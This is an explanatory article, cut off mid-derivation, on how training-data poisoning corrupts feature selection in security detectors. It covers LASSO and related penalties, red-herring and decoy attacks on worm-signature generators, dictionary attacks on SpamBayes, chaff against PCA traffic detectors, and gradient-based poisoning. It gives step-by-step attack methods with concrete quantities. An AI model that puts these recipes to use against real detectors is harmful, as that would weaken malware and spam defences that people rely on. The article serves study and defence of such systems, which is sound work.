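# Feature Selection under Training-Data Poisoning

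## What feature selection does and what a poisoning attacker can do

In feature selection, an engineer or an algorithm keeps some of the measured properties of the data and discards the rest, either before or while fitting a model. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the finished system works badly or in the attacker's favour. Both matter in security software such as spam filters and malware detectors, whose builders have far more properties than they can use and get much of their training data from strangers. In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) thought it unclear whether selection was "beneficial or even counterproductive" under those conditions.

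Malware keeps changing, so the operator of a program that sorts PDF files into harmful and harmless retrains it on new files from outside. Users upload some of these files. Others come from honeypots, which are machines the operator deliberately leaves open to infection, or from VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files for anyone who submits them. PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDFs, also asked users to check its verdicts on submitted files, and their answers could go into the next update. If the program selects 30 of 114 file properties to use, anyone who can upload a file can slightly influence which 30 it selects.

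People have already submitted odd files through such channels. An entry in the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID, 2023) describes a case that researchers at the security company McAfee found on VirusTotal. Someone had used a code-rewriting tool called metame to produce mutant variants, all with the same compile time, from a piece of ransomware (malware that locks a victim's data for money). Some of the variants would not run but still counted as members of the same ransomware family, so a detector trained on the site's examples of that family would have learned partly from files that could not infect anything.

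### From files to weights

The training set is the collection of examples from which the model learns. In the PDF case each example is a file, which the program describes by *d* numbers, the features, and by one label: +1 for malicious, −1 for harmless. A feature might be the number of times that a certain keyword occurs in the file's internal structure, such as the keyword that announces embedded JavaScript. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results with a constant *b*:

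f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

If the sum is above zero, the verdict is "malicious". A feature with weight zero has no influence on any verdict, so it can be removed from the program.

Dropping features can help even when nobody is attacking. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, list faster training, cheaper measurement, models that people can understand and, often, better predictions. In their examples, a text classifier may start from a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands of words, and a study of gene activity in cancer may have 6,000 to 60,000 variables for fewer than 100 patients. With so many features and so few examples, some features will match the labels by chance, and a model that relies on them will do worse on new cases, so a subset of the features can give better predictions than the full set.

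Guyon and Elisseeff classify the methods by how much they involve the model. A filter doesn't involve the model at all. It computes a statistic for each feature, such as the correlation between a keyword's count and the label, and keeps the features with the highest scores. Filters are fast because they only need to compute and sort *d* scores, but a simple filter like this misses features that are useful only in combination. Guyon and Elisseeff constructed a case in which the label depends on whether two features differ. The pair separates the classes well, but each feature is useless alone, so a ranking by individual scores would discard both.

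A wrapper trains a model on different subsets of features and compares how well each version predicts. The usual example is forward selection, which starts with no features, trains one model for each feature it could add, keeps the feature whose model did best on held-out data, and repeats. Choosing 30 of 114 features this way means testing 114 + 113 + … + 85 = 2,985 subsets. Each choice depends on the ones before it, so a different choice at an early step can lead to a very different final set.

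Embedded methods select features while fitting the model. Decision trees do this by using only the features on which they split. LASSO, a form of linear regression that has become the standard case for studies of poisoning, is also an embedded method. An attacker has to change a statistic to manipulate a filter, an estimate of accuracy to manipulate a wrapper, and the fit itself to manipulate an embedded method.

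### Three penalties

LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net all choose the weights and the constant that minimise one common objective, which Xiao and colleagues write as

(1/n) Σᵢ ½ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ Ω(w)

Here *n* is the number of training examples and yᵢ is the label of example *i*. The sum is the average squared loss: it grows as the output of the classifier moves away from the labels. Ω(w) is a penalty on the size of the weights, and the penalty strength λ fixes how much that penalty counts against a good fit. The methods differ only in Ω:

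- LASSO: Ω(w) = |w₁| + … + |w_d|
- Ridge: Ω(w) = ½ (w₁² + … + w_d²)
- Elastic net: ρ times the LASSO penalty plus (1 − ρ) times the ridge penalty, with ρ between 0 and 1

The most direct penalty would count the non-zero weights, but that makes the problem NP-hard, so in practice no known method reliably solves large cases in reasonable time. Methods use the sum of absolute values as a workable substitute.

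This substitute can produce weights of exactly zero, not just small ones, because of how its penalty grows near zero. Under LASSO, raising a weight from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.01λ to the penalty, and every further step of that size adds the same amount. A feature's weight stays at zero if the first step doesn't improve the fit by more than that. Under ridge, a small step away from zero adds almost nothing to the penalty, so any feature with the slightest use gets some weight. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) illustrates the difference with a picture that most textbooks still print. For two weights, a cap on the sum of absolute values confines the solution to a square standing on one corner, and the best fit within the square is often at a corner, where one weight is zero. The ridge cap confines the solution to a circle, which has no corners, so the best fit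 rarely has a weight of exactly zero.

A case with a single weight shows the difference in numbers. Ryan Tibshirani, in *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression*, a set of lecture notes, works out the solutions. Suppose that the fit alone would give a feature the weight *c*, and that the features are uncorrelated and on a common scale. LASSO moves *c* towards zero by λ and stops if it gets there. Ridge divides *c* by 1 + λ when the penalty carries the factor ½, as it does above. The elastic net does some of each. With λ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5 the results are:

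| Weight without penalty | LASSO | Ridge | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 1.40 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |

Of the three features, LASSO keeps one, the elastic net keeps two, and ridge keeps all three. A larger λ would generally make LASSO keep fewer. Because ridge drops no features by itself, it becomes a selection method only when someone chooses a number *k*, sorts the features by absolute weight, and keeps the top *k*.

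LASSO and the elastic net also differ in how they handle correlated features. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) points out that LASSO tends to select one feature from a highly correlated group, and that its choice is largely arbitrary. The elastic net tends to keep or drop the whole group. If two PDF keywords nearly always occur together, LASSO's choice between them may depend on a few files, which an outsider can supply.

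### Poisoning, evasion and backdoors

Poisoning happens before or during training, whereas evasion happens afterwards, when an attacker changes an input until the trained model misclassifies it. For example, the attacker might add keywords typical of harmless PDFs to a malicious one. Evasion does not change which features were selected, but the selection affects how easy evasion is. A detector is easy to evade if it uses few features and an attacker can easily change all of them.

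In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern to some training examples and gives them the label she wants, so the model learns to connect the two. Later she adds the same pattern to an input, and the model gives it that label. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the method to a 2017 attack on image classifiers in which the pattern was a small patch in the picture. It describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control over both training and test data.

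Studies usually measure the size of a poisoning attack by the poisoning fraction, which is the number of injected points divided by the total number of training points after the injection. An attacker who adds 75 files to 300 clean ones has a poisoning fraction of 75/375, or 20%. Some studies divide by the number of clean points instead, which gives 25% for the same attack.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

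Xiao and colleagues describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. They adapted this scheme for feature selection from earlier work on attacks against classifiers and clustering.

An attacker may aim to violate availability, integrity or privacy. An availability attack tries to make the system fail broadly. Against feature selection, that means forcing the choice of features that give the largest possible error on new data. An integrity attack changes the selected set only slightly, to make later evasion easier, while the system keeps working for everybody else. For example, a spammer might try to keep the words in her own messages out of the filter's vocabulary, or a malware author might try to get features selected that she can alter freely. A privacy attack would work out which features the system uses and infer something from them about the training data or the users. Xiao and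 colleagues include privacy attacks for completeness but call them very speculative, partly because selection methods are typically so unstable that an outsider would struggle to reverse-engineer them.

For any of these goals, the attack can be targeted at particular features or indiscriminate, where any change to the selected set is enough.

The NIST taxonomy has the same three goals for attacks on predictive models, but it uses "targeted" differently. Vassilev and colleagues define a targeted poisoning attack as one that changes the model's prediction on a small number of chosen inputs. An attack that keeps the JavaScript keyword out of a PDF detector is targeted in the sense of Xiao and colleagues because it aims at one feature. But it would help every malicious file that relies on JavaScript, which is too many inputs for the attack to count as targeted in the NIST sense.

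The 2015 scheme divides the attacker's knowledge into three parts: the training data, how the system computes its features, and the selection algorithm with its criterion. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows all three. Few real attackers would, and the case is useful mainly as an upper bound on the damage. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the features and the algorithm but not the training data. She collects surrogate data from the same kind of source, for instance with her own honeypots, uses that data to design the poison, and then injects the poison into the real system.

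NIST classifies attackers' knowledge as white-box, gray-box or black-box. White-box corresponds to perfect knowledge. Gray-box covers everything between full and minimal knowledge, and the limited-knowledge attacker is near the well-informed end because she still knows exactly what the detector measures and how it selects features. Black-box attackers know little or nothing about the system beyond what its ordinary interface reveals, and Xiao and colleagues don't define such a case. A result for limited knowledge is therefore weak evidence about an outsider who has to guess the features.

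The attacker's capability is how much of the training data she controls, and in what way. In poisoning studies, she can commonly inject a small percentage of the training points, with feature values she chooses within a permitted range. Labels are often harder to control. If the operator collects files from honeypots and labels them with antivirus software, she has to build files that the antivirus will label the way she needs. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack under this restriction clean-label poisoning. In their example, which is close to the PDF case, attackers submit program files to a threat-intelligence platform, and antivirus signatures or some other external method supplies the labels. An attacker who can set labels freely in an experiment may not be able to do so in practice.

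The attacker's goal, knowledge and capability define an optimisation problem. She looks for the set of poisoned points A′ that maximises W(A′; θ) within the limits of her capability, where W measures success at the goal and θ stands for what she knows. If her knowledge is limited, she computes W on surrogate data and hopes that the result carries over to the real data.

### Measuring how far the selection has moved

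An attack on feature selection changes the selected set, so researchers need a way to compare the sets selected before and after poisoning. Counting the shared features is not enough, because some overlap occurs by chance. Two sets of 30 features drawn at random from 114 share about 8 on average, and two sets of 50 share about 22.

Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed a correction in 2007. Her concern had nothing to do with attackers. She wanted to know whether repeated runs of forward selection on different splits of the same data agreed with each other, and whether one could trust the result if they did not. For two sets of *k* features each, out of *d*, with *r* features in common, the index takes the observed overlap minus the overlap expected by chance, and divides it by the largest possible overlap minus the same chance value. Each of the *k* features in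 one set has a probability of k/d of also being in the other, so the chance overlap is k²/d. The largest possible overlap is *k*. Multiplying through by *d* gives

(rd − k²) / (k(d − k))

Xiao and colleagues worked with 114 PDF keywords, so d = 114. For k = 30, the denominator k(d − k) is 30 × 84 = 2,520, and k² is 900.

- With 30 shared features the index is (3,420 − 900)/2,520 = 1.
- With 20 shared features it is (2,280 − 900)/2,520, about 0.55.
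- With 8 shared features it is (912 − 900)/2,520, or practically 0.

Two sets with no features in common would score about −0.36. The index can reach −1 only if each set holds half of all the features. It also requires sets of equal size, but LASSO may keep a different number of features when trained on poisoned data. Xiao and colleagues therefore ranked the features by absolute weight and compared the top *k* of each ranking.

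Kuncheva averaged the index over all pairs of runs, without treating any run as the correct one. A poisoning study instead compares each selection with one made from clean data, and an index near zero means that the attacker has made the selection no more like the clean one than a random draw would be. The index suits availability attacks but can miss an integrity attack almost completely. If the attacker swaps one keyword out of 30, the index is still about 0.95, even though that keyword may be the only one the attacker cared about. A low index also doesn't prove that the detector has become worse, because a different set of features may predict nearly as well when many features carry the same information.

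### Two opposed expectations

One can expect feature selection to help against poisoning because it is meant to remove noise, and injected points are a kind of noise to the operator. It also leaves fewer inputs to corrupt. If the detector has discarded a rare keyword, an attacker who fills her files with it has no effect through that keyword, and a backdoor whose pattern consists of discarded features cannot be triggered. LASSO in particular had a reputation for robustness. It keeps few features, which makes the model less sensitive to random variation in the training data but also makes it fit the data somewhat less closely.

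One can just as well expect selection to do harm, because the system also learns which features to keep from the corrupted data. Selection is all-or-nothing. Poisoning may make a weight somewhat too high or too low, but a dropped feature contributes nothing until the next round of selection. Tibshirani noted in 1996, without considering attackers, that small changes in the data can lead subset selection to very different models, and he offered LASSO as a more stable alternative. When few features remain, each also has more influence on the system's output.

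Xiao and colleagues made LASSO's choice of features almost random by poisoning less than 5% of the training points. They attribute the harm to systematic error, or bias. Methods that keep few features, such as LASSO, reduce the error from random variation but increase bias. Poisoning adds to this bias because the attacker chooses every poisoned point to push the fit in one direction.

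## Early attacks on worm, spam and network-traffic detectors

Researchers attacked the step that turns raw data into features almost a decade before Xiao and colleagues tested LASSO. Poisoning can corrupt a detector's representation (the strings, words or combined measurements it uses to describe each input) or its classifier, which weighs those features to classify the input. If the representation is corrupted, even a well-fitted classifier may lack the information it needs. The studies from 2006 to 2015 include attacks on both, and some that are hard to assign to either because the system used the same statistic to choose and weight its features.

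### Strings that identify a worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer by exploiting a flaw in their software. In the mid-2000s several research groups built systems that collected suspicious network traffic and extracted a signature from it, meaning a set of byte strings that a filter could use to recognise and block the worm. Whoever writes a worm can encrypt or scramble most of each copy, but a few strings usually have to stay the same for the exploit to work. Polygraph, which James Newsome, Brad Karp and Dawn Song presented in 2005, searched for those strings. In its simplest mode it kept every string that occurred in all the collected worm samples, and a filter blocked any traffic that contained all of those strings. This is feature selection with a strict criterion, since a single sample that lacks a string is enough to rule that string out.

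A year after introducing Polygraph, Newsome, Karp and Song showed in *Paragraph* that a worm's author can mislead the system just by adding useless strings, which they called red herrings, to her own worm. Every sample is a real worm with the correct label, so more careful labelling does not help.

In one version of the attack, the attacker puts the same 400 useless strings into every copy of the worm. Polygraph selects all 400 along with the real ones. Once the filter is in use, the attacker leaves one of the 400 out of new copies, so they no longer match. When Polygraph next catches a sample, it drops that string from the filter, and the attacker leaves out another. Even if Polygraph updates after every sample, the filter misses all new copies until Polygraph has collected 400 of them.

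The other version is simpler to carry out, because the attacker does not have to react to the filter. Each copy contains each of α useless strings with probability *p*. After *s* samples, about αpˢ of the strings have occurred in every sample by chance, and these go into the signature. A new copy matches only if it contains all of them, so the expected share of worms that the filter misses is

F(s) = 1 − p^(αpˢ)

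With α = 400, p = 0.995 and 100 samples, the signature contains about 242 useless strings. A new copy of the worm has about a 30% chance of containing all 242, so the filter misses about 70% of the worms. Newsome and colleagues hid the strings in 800 bytes of padding that a real exploit against a web server already needed. They tested the resulting signatures on batches of 1,000 new copies, and the rates they measured agreed with the formula.

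They also calculated how far such a worm would spread among a million vulnerable computers if Polygraph monitored 1,000 addresses. Without red herrings, the filter stops the worm after 4,990 infections, or about 0.5% of the computers. With them, the worm infects 330,000 computers if its author drops the red herrings one at a time, and 305,000 if each copy contains a random selection. These numbers come from a model that favours the defender in one important respect, because it assumes that every filter receives each new signature instantly.

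Hamsa, a competing system, resisted poisoning better than Polygraph. It stopped adding strings to a signature once the signature caused few enough false alarms on normal traffic. In the setting where Polygraph missed 70% of the worms, Hamsa missed 5%. But Newsome and colleagues argued that an attacker who could also get *n* noise samples into Hamsa's training data could force it through up to *n* rounds of relearning. *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) later used red-herring attacks to prove lower bounds for learning worm signatures, so the difficulty is not specific to one system's design.

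### Decoy traffic

Polygraph's inventors expected some harmless traffic to get into the suspicious pool by accident, and they reported that the system could cope even when 80% of the pool was noise. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) tested noise designed by an attacker. Each time the simulated worm attacked a computer, it also sent one or two decoys to the same address. A honeypot or port-scan detector would put the decoys into the suspicious pool along with the worm, because they came from the same source.

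The decoys took advantage of how Polygraph handled noise, which was to group the samples step by step, each time merging the two groups whose shared strings were rarest in normal traffic. Two real worms share the short strings that the exploit requires. The attacker left those strings out of each decoy and included some longer random strings copied from the worm it accompanied. Polygraph therefore tended to pair each worm with its decoy and extract the random strings that only those two shared, producing a signature that would not match the next copy of the worm.

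Polygraph could also produce a Bayes signature, which scores each string by how much more often it occurs in suspicious traffic than in normal traffic. The filter adds up the scores and blocks anything above a threshold. Red herrings do not work here, since Polygraph sets the threshold by counting false alarms on normal traffic, where the useless strings don't occur. Newsome and colleagues instead proposed using strings that occur together in a small share of normal traffic. If each worm copy contains some of these strings, they all get high scores, and a harmless request that contains the full set can score higher than the worm. They worked out mathematically when this would succeed.

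Perdisci and colleagues ran an attack of this type. They took two strings that each appeared in about 12% of web requests, "Firefox/0.10.1" and "shockwave-flash", cut them into overlapping nine-character fragments, and put the fragments into the decoys. In one resulting signature, Polygraph correctly included the exploit's own string, with a score of 8.47, but it also included many of the fragments, with a typical score of only about 1. A request from someone using that version of Firefox contained all the Firefox fragments, and their scores added up. With one decoy per worm, the best threshold that still caught every worm blocked 11.74% of normal requests, and any higher threshold missed every worm.

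To defeat Polygraph completely, an attacker had to spoil all three types of signature it could generate. With one decoy per worm, which made half the suspicious pool decoys, the attack succeeded in 44% of 45 runs with one choice of strings and in 20% of 20 runs with another. With two decoys per worm, the rates rose to 62% and 85%, respectively. Perdisci and colleagues concluded that a pool with 50% decoys could defeat Polygraph most of the time. Their figures support this for some individual signature types, but not for all three together. They tested the attack on their own reconstruction of Polygraph because its software was not public.

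Neither group tested a defence. Perdisci and colleagues considered filtering out known fragments, but the attacker has hundreds of strings to choose from and can change them every few minutes. Both groups favoured analysing what the traffic does. A defender who runs the vulnerable program under observation can see which bytes trigger the flaw and ignore strings that have no effect on it.

### Word scores in a spam filter

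Newsome and colleagues had suggested a similar attack on spam filters, in which spam full of phrases from job-offer letters might teach a filter to block real job offers. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested such attacks on SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads.

SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1. Apart from a correction for rare words, the score is the share of spam messages that contain the word, divided by the sum of that share and the corresponding share of legitimate messages. To classify a new message as spam, legitimate or unsure, SpamBayes combines the scores of at most 150 of its words. It chooses the words with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignores any with scores between 0.4 and 0.6. SpamBayes therefore selects features separately for each message, using scores computed from the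 training mail.

The attacker in this study could write any text in the body of an email but could not choose the email's label. The victim trained on all of her emails, correctly labeled as spam. In the dictionary attack, each email contained either an English dictionary of 98,568 words or the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a collection of online discussion groups.

Suppose, for example, that the training mail has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and that "meeting" occurs in 50 of each. Its score is 0.5, so SpamBayes ignores it. After 101 attack emails containing the word, it occurs in 151 of 5,101 spam messages and its score rises to about 0.75, so it now counts as evidence of spam. If the attack emails also contain a word that used to occur only in 20 legitimate messages, that word's score rises from nearly 0 to about 0.83. The attack therefore changes both which words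 SpamBayes uses and what they indicate, so one cannot cleanly separate damage to the representation from damage to the classifier.

SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail after the Usenet version of the attack added 101 emails to 10,000 ordinary ones, a poisoning fraction of 1%. At a poisoning fraction of 2%, the attack emails contained over six times as many words as all the other training mail together, so an operator who looked at message length would have noticed them.

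A focused attack is less conspicuous and aims to make the victim miss one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing the words she expects in that message. Nelson and colleagues tried this on 20 target messages, adding 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed only 30% of the words correctly, the filter stopped classifying 60% of the targets as legitimate.

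One of the two defences tested, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), trains a small filter with and without each new email and discards the email if it makes the filter much worse on a set of other messages. On average, each dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 in a validation set of 50, while the most harmful ordinary spam email reduced it by 4.4. RONI therefore caught every dictionary email without discarding any ordinary spam, but the test was small, with 120 ordinary spam emails and training sets of 20 messages. RONI failed against the focused attack because those emails affect how the filter classifies a message that has not arrived yet.

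The other defence used the training data to recalculate the thresholds between spam, unsure and legitimate mail, on the assumption that an attack raises all scores together. It kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but even at a poisoning fraction of 1%, the filter classified almost all spam as unsure.

### Principal components of network traffic

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted combination of measurements along which the data vary most, then the combination at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Keeping the first few combinations gives a compact description of the data. Unlike feature selection, PCA builds new features from the old ones, but both determine which information reaches the rest of the system.

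Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, studied a PCA detector for large networks. The detector describes normal traffic on all the network's links with a few components, four for Abilene, a backbone network in the United States. It treats traffic that these components can't account for as abnormal, and raises an alarm if there is too much of it. The attacker wants to send a denial-of-service attack, a flood of traffic meant to knock out a victim, across the network without setting off the alarm.

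An attacker who plans to flood a network route can prepare by adding extra traffic, which Rubinstein and colleagues call chaff, to that route during the week from which the detector learns. Chaff makes the traffic on the route vary more. Principal component analysis (PCA) picks out the directions of greatest variation, so its components shift towards the route, and a flood along it the following week looks like normal traffic. The attacker doesn't need to control any labels because the detector learns from unlabelled traffic. The attack works even if the rule that raises the alarm is unchanged, which makes it the clearest early case of an attack on the representation.

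Rubinstein and colleagues used recorded Abilene traffic and simulated a flood on each of 144 routes in every five-minute interval of a week. Without chaff, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. An attacker who could see only the traffic on her own link, and added chaff when that link was already busy, raised the miss rate to 28% by increasing the average traffic on the affected links by 10%. An attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, raised the miss rate to 38% with the same increase and eventually to more than 90%. Rubinstein and colleagues considered this second attacker unrealistic and included her to find the limits of the method. The 10% is not directly comparable with the 1% in the SpamBayes study, because it measures added traffic rather than the fraction of training data poisoned, and chaff can alter measurements throughout the week.

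A patient attacker can get by with less chaff by starting with a little and adding slightly more every week, which the paper calls a Boiling Frog attack. The detector removes anything it flags as abnormal before it retrains, but each week's chaff makes the next week's look more normal. When the average traffic on the attacked links grew by 5% a week, the detector missed half of the floods after three weeks, and it had rejected only about 5% of the chaff. This test used artificial traffic that stayed the same from week to week apart from the attack, because real Abilene traffic changed too much for the detector to work reliably over longer periods.

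The defence, also called ANTIDOTE, replaces the measure of variation. Ordinary PCA uses the variance, which a few extreme values can dominate. ANTIDOTE looks for directions with a large median absolute deviation, which is the median of the values' distances from their own median. For the values 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13, this is 2. If an attacker changes the 13 to 100, the median absolute deviation is still 2, but the standard deviation rises from about 2 to about 34. ANTIDOTE also uses medians to set its alarm threshold, and assumes that large deviations are more common than a normal distribution would predict.

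Rubinstein and colleagues found that chaff had little effect on the robust model, which performed about as well as ordinary PCA when there was no attack. In one example with 35% chaff, the first component of ordinary PCA turned sharply towards the attacked route, while the robust version's first component moved noticeably less. The defence limits the influence of extreme values, as do later methods for robust regression. There is less reason to trust it against an attacker whose points look ordinary individually.

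### Topics in a collection of documents

Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) condenses text, similar to how PCA condenses measurements. It treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities, and infers both from which words occur together. An analyst can then describe a document by its shares of a few dozen topics instead of by thousands of words.

Because LDA relies on words occurring together, an attacker can add documents in which two otherwise unrelated words repeatedly appear together, making LDA more likely to put them in the same topic. In 2015 Mei and Zhu demonstrated an attack on LDA that, according to Xiao and colleagues, drove the choice of relevant topics towards what the attacker wanted. The attack again targeted the representation. LDA needs no labels and does not classify documents itself, so the damage affects whatever person or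 program uses the topics afterwards.

### Support vector machines and the gradient method

Most of these attacks relied on a property of one particular system, for example that Polygraph keeps only strings common to all samples or that PCA picks the directions of greatest variance. In 2012, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov's *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* described a more general procedure for calculating where to place a poisoned point. Its target was a classifier with a fixed set of features, so the attack did not change which features the classifier used.

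A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest possible margin, while allowing some training points to fall on the wrong side with a penalty. Only the points on or inside the margin, or on the wrong side of it, determine the boundary. An attacker who wants to shift the boundary as far as possible with one point faces a bilevel problem, an optimisation whose objective depends on the solution of another. She would have to retrain the SVM for each position of her point to measure the damage, and with 784 features there are far too many positions to try.

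Biggio and colleagues avoided this search by using the equations that a trained SVM has to satisfy. If the poisoned point moves very slightly, the equations still have to hold, and from this one can calculate how the boundary will shift without training again. The attacker also has a validation set, and can calculate how the shift would change the error on it. This gives her the gradient, the direction in which moving the point increases the error fastest. The procedure is as follows:

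1. Copy a training point from the class under attack and give it the other class's label.
2. Calculate the gradient and move the point a small step in that direction.
3. Update the SVM and repeat until the error on the validation set stops rising.

The steps have to be small because the calculation holds only while the same training points determine the boundary. The result is only a local maximum, so another starting point might lead to a more harmful position.

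Biggio and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits, using an SVM to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. Each of an image's 784 pixels was a feature. In the runs they show in detail, adding one poisoned image to 100 clean ones raised the error on new images from 2–5% to 15–20%. Most of the increase came from optimising the poisoned image, since the same mislabelled image did much less harm before the attack altered it. The changes made visual sense. The lower part of a 7, for example, straightened until it resembled a 1.

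The training set was very small, so a single point had more influence than it would have among thousands. In repeated runs, the error grew steadily with the fraction of poisoned images, but the results varied a lot from run to run. The attacker also knew the training data and set the labels herself. Biggio and colleagues called this control over labels an important practical limitation, and they tested no defence. Turning the calculated features back into a real object is easy for an image, where the features are the pixels, but much harder for an email or a program.

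The procedure can also be applied to learning methods other than SVMs. It requires a method whose solution satisfies known equations, so that an attacker can calculate how the solution changes when a training point moves. LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net all meet this condition, and Xiao and colleagues, including Biggio, later adapted the procedure to them. With LASSO, a change in the solution can also add a feature to the model or remove one.

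## How injected points change what LASSO selects

LASSO leaves a feature out of the model if the feature explains too little of the error left by the selected features. An attacker can get such a feature selected by injecting points in which it is correlated with the label. The number of points she needs follows from a condition that every LASSO solution satisfies.

### When a feature enters the model

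The condition is simplest for a version of LASSO without the constant *b*, which minimises

‖y − Xw‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁

Here X is the table of feature values, with one row per training point and one column per feature, and y is the list of labels. A point's residual is its label minus the model's output. The first term is the sum of the squared residuals, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

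Whether LASSO should select an unselected feature depends on the product of the feature's column with the residuals, which is the sum over training points of the feature's value times the residual. If this product is positive, giving the feature a tiny positive weight ε lowers the squared error by about 2ε times the product and raises the penalty by 2λε. The feature therefore stays unselected while the absolute value of its product is at most λ, and is selected once it is larger. For a selected feature, the absolute value is exactly λ, because LASSO increases the size of the weight until a further increase would raise the penalty as much as it lowers the squared error.

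Suppose there are 300 clean points, λ is 20, and an unselected feature has a product of 12. The attacker injects points with the value 1 for this feature, 0 for all others, and the label 1. The feature has no weight, so the model outputs 0 for each injected point. The residual is therefore 1, and each point adds 1 to the product. The injected points add nothing to the other features' products, so the rest of the solution doesn't change. After eight points, the product is 20 and the weight is still zero. The ninth raises the product to 21, and LASSO selects the feature. The poisoning fraction is 9/309, or 2.9%. If the product had been −12, the attacker would have used the label −1.

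*A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) proves that this attack works on any data set and that the number of points needed is about λ minus the absolute product. An attacker who can see the training data can pick the feature that needs the fewest points.

A newly selected feature has little influence. Suppose the squares of its clean values add up to 100 and its column is orthogonal to those of the selected features. After *k* injected points, its weight is (12 + k − 20)/(100 + k). With nine points, the weight is 1/109, or about 0.009, which would hardly change a prediction. With 75 points, a poisoning fraction of 20%, it is 0.38. Under the same assumptions, removing a selected feature with a weight of 0.3 takes 30 points with the opposite label, a poisoning fraction of 9.1%. A small attack can therefore swap features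 close to the threshold, but removing the strongest ones takes more points.

Xiao and colleagues average the loss over the *n* training points and halve it, so the product has to exceed *n* times their penalty strength. The example's λ of 20 corresponds to 20/300, or about 0.067, in their version. Each injected point then also raises the threshold by about 0.067, but the ninth still gets the feature selected, because the product is 21 and the threshold is 20.6. Their classifier also has a constant *b*, which rises when the attacker injects positive labels. This cancels part of her gain if the feature is common in the clean data.

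All this depends on a limit to the feature values. If the attacker could give the feature the value 9, a single point would have the effect of nine, and she can repeat a keyword thousands of times in one PDF file. Öllerer, Croux and Alfons (2015) note in *The Influence Function of Penalized Regression Estimators* that one outlier can make LASSO's estimates completely unreliable, whatever the size of the training set. Xiao and colleagues therefore counted at most 20 occurrences of each keyword and divided the count by 20, so that every feature lay between 0 and 1. The cap did not reduce accuracy on clean data. Deng and colleagues restrict injected values to between −1 and 1 for the same reason. In their setting a residual can't exceed 2, so no other permitted point could add more than twice as much to the product as the simple attack's point does. They call the simple attack almost optimal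 for adding a particular feature.

### Searching for the most harmful points

Xiao and colleagues consider an attacker who wants to raise the classification error as much as possible, which is a broader aim than adding one feature. She can change all the feature values of the points she injects, but she doesn't change their labels after choosing them at the start.

This is a bilevel problem. For a single injected point x_c, the attacker maximises

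W = (1/m) Σⱼ ½ (f(x̂ⱼ) − ŷⱼ)² + λ Ω(w)

where *w* and *b* are the weights and constant that the victim's method would learn from the training data plus x_c. The sum runs over *m* points that the attacker already has. These are the clean training data or, if she doesn't have them, surrogate data, on which she also simulates the training. W leaves out the injected point, because the detector will not have to classify it later.

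W is the victim's training objective evaluated without the poison. With perfect knowledge, the clean model therefore has the lowest possible W, and any poison that moves the weights either raises W or leaves it unchanged. W does not measure how many selected features change, so the attack disturbs the selected set only because doing so helps to increase the loss and the penalty.

To increase W step by step, the attacker needs its gradient with respect to the feature values of x_c:

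∂W/∂x_c = (1/m) Σⱼ (f(x̂ⱼ) − ŷⱼ) (x̂ⱼᵀ ∂w/∂x_c + ∂b/∂x_c) + λ r ∂w/∂x_c

In each term of the sum, the first factor is the model's current error on a clean point, and the second is how much the output for that point changes when x_c moves. The last term is the change in the penalty, where *r* is the slope of Ω. For LASSO, *r* is +1 for a feature with positive weight and −1 for one with negative weight. At zero weight, *r* can take any value from −1 to +1 because the absolute value has a kink there.

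The attacker can compute everything here directly except ∂w/∂x_c and ∂b/∂x_c, which describe how the trained model changes when the point changes. With 114 keywords, ∂w/∂x_c has 114 × 114 entries, one for the effect of each feature value on each weight.

Xiao and colleagues get them without retraining, as in the attack on support vector machines, from the conditions that a trained model satisfies:

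(1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) xᵢ + λ r = 0

(1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) = 0

These sums include the injected point. For LASSO, the first line restates the entry condition. It sets *r* for each unselected feature to that feature's product divided by the threshold, so *r* = 12/20 = 0.6 in the example above. The attacker therefore doesn't have to try every slope the kink allows.

Both conditions still have to hold after x_c moves slightly, so setting their derivatives to zero gives a system of linear equations:

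(S + λv) ∂w/∂x_c + μ ∂b/∂x_c = −(1/n) (x_c wᵀ + (f(x_c) − y_c) I)

μᵀ ∂w/∂x_c + ∂b/∂x_c = −(1/n) wᵀ

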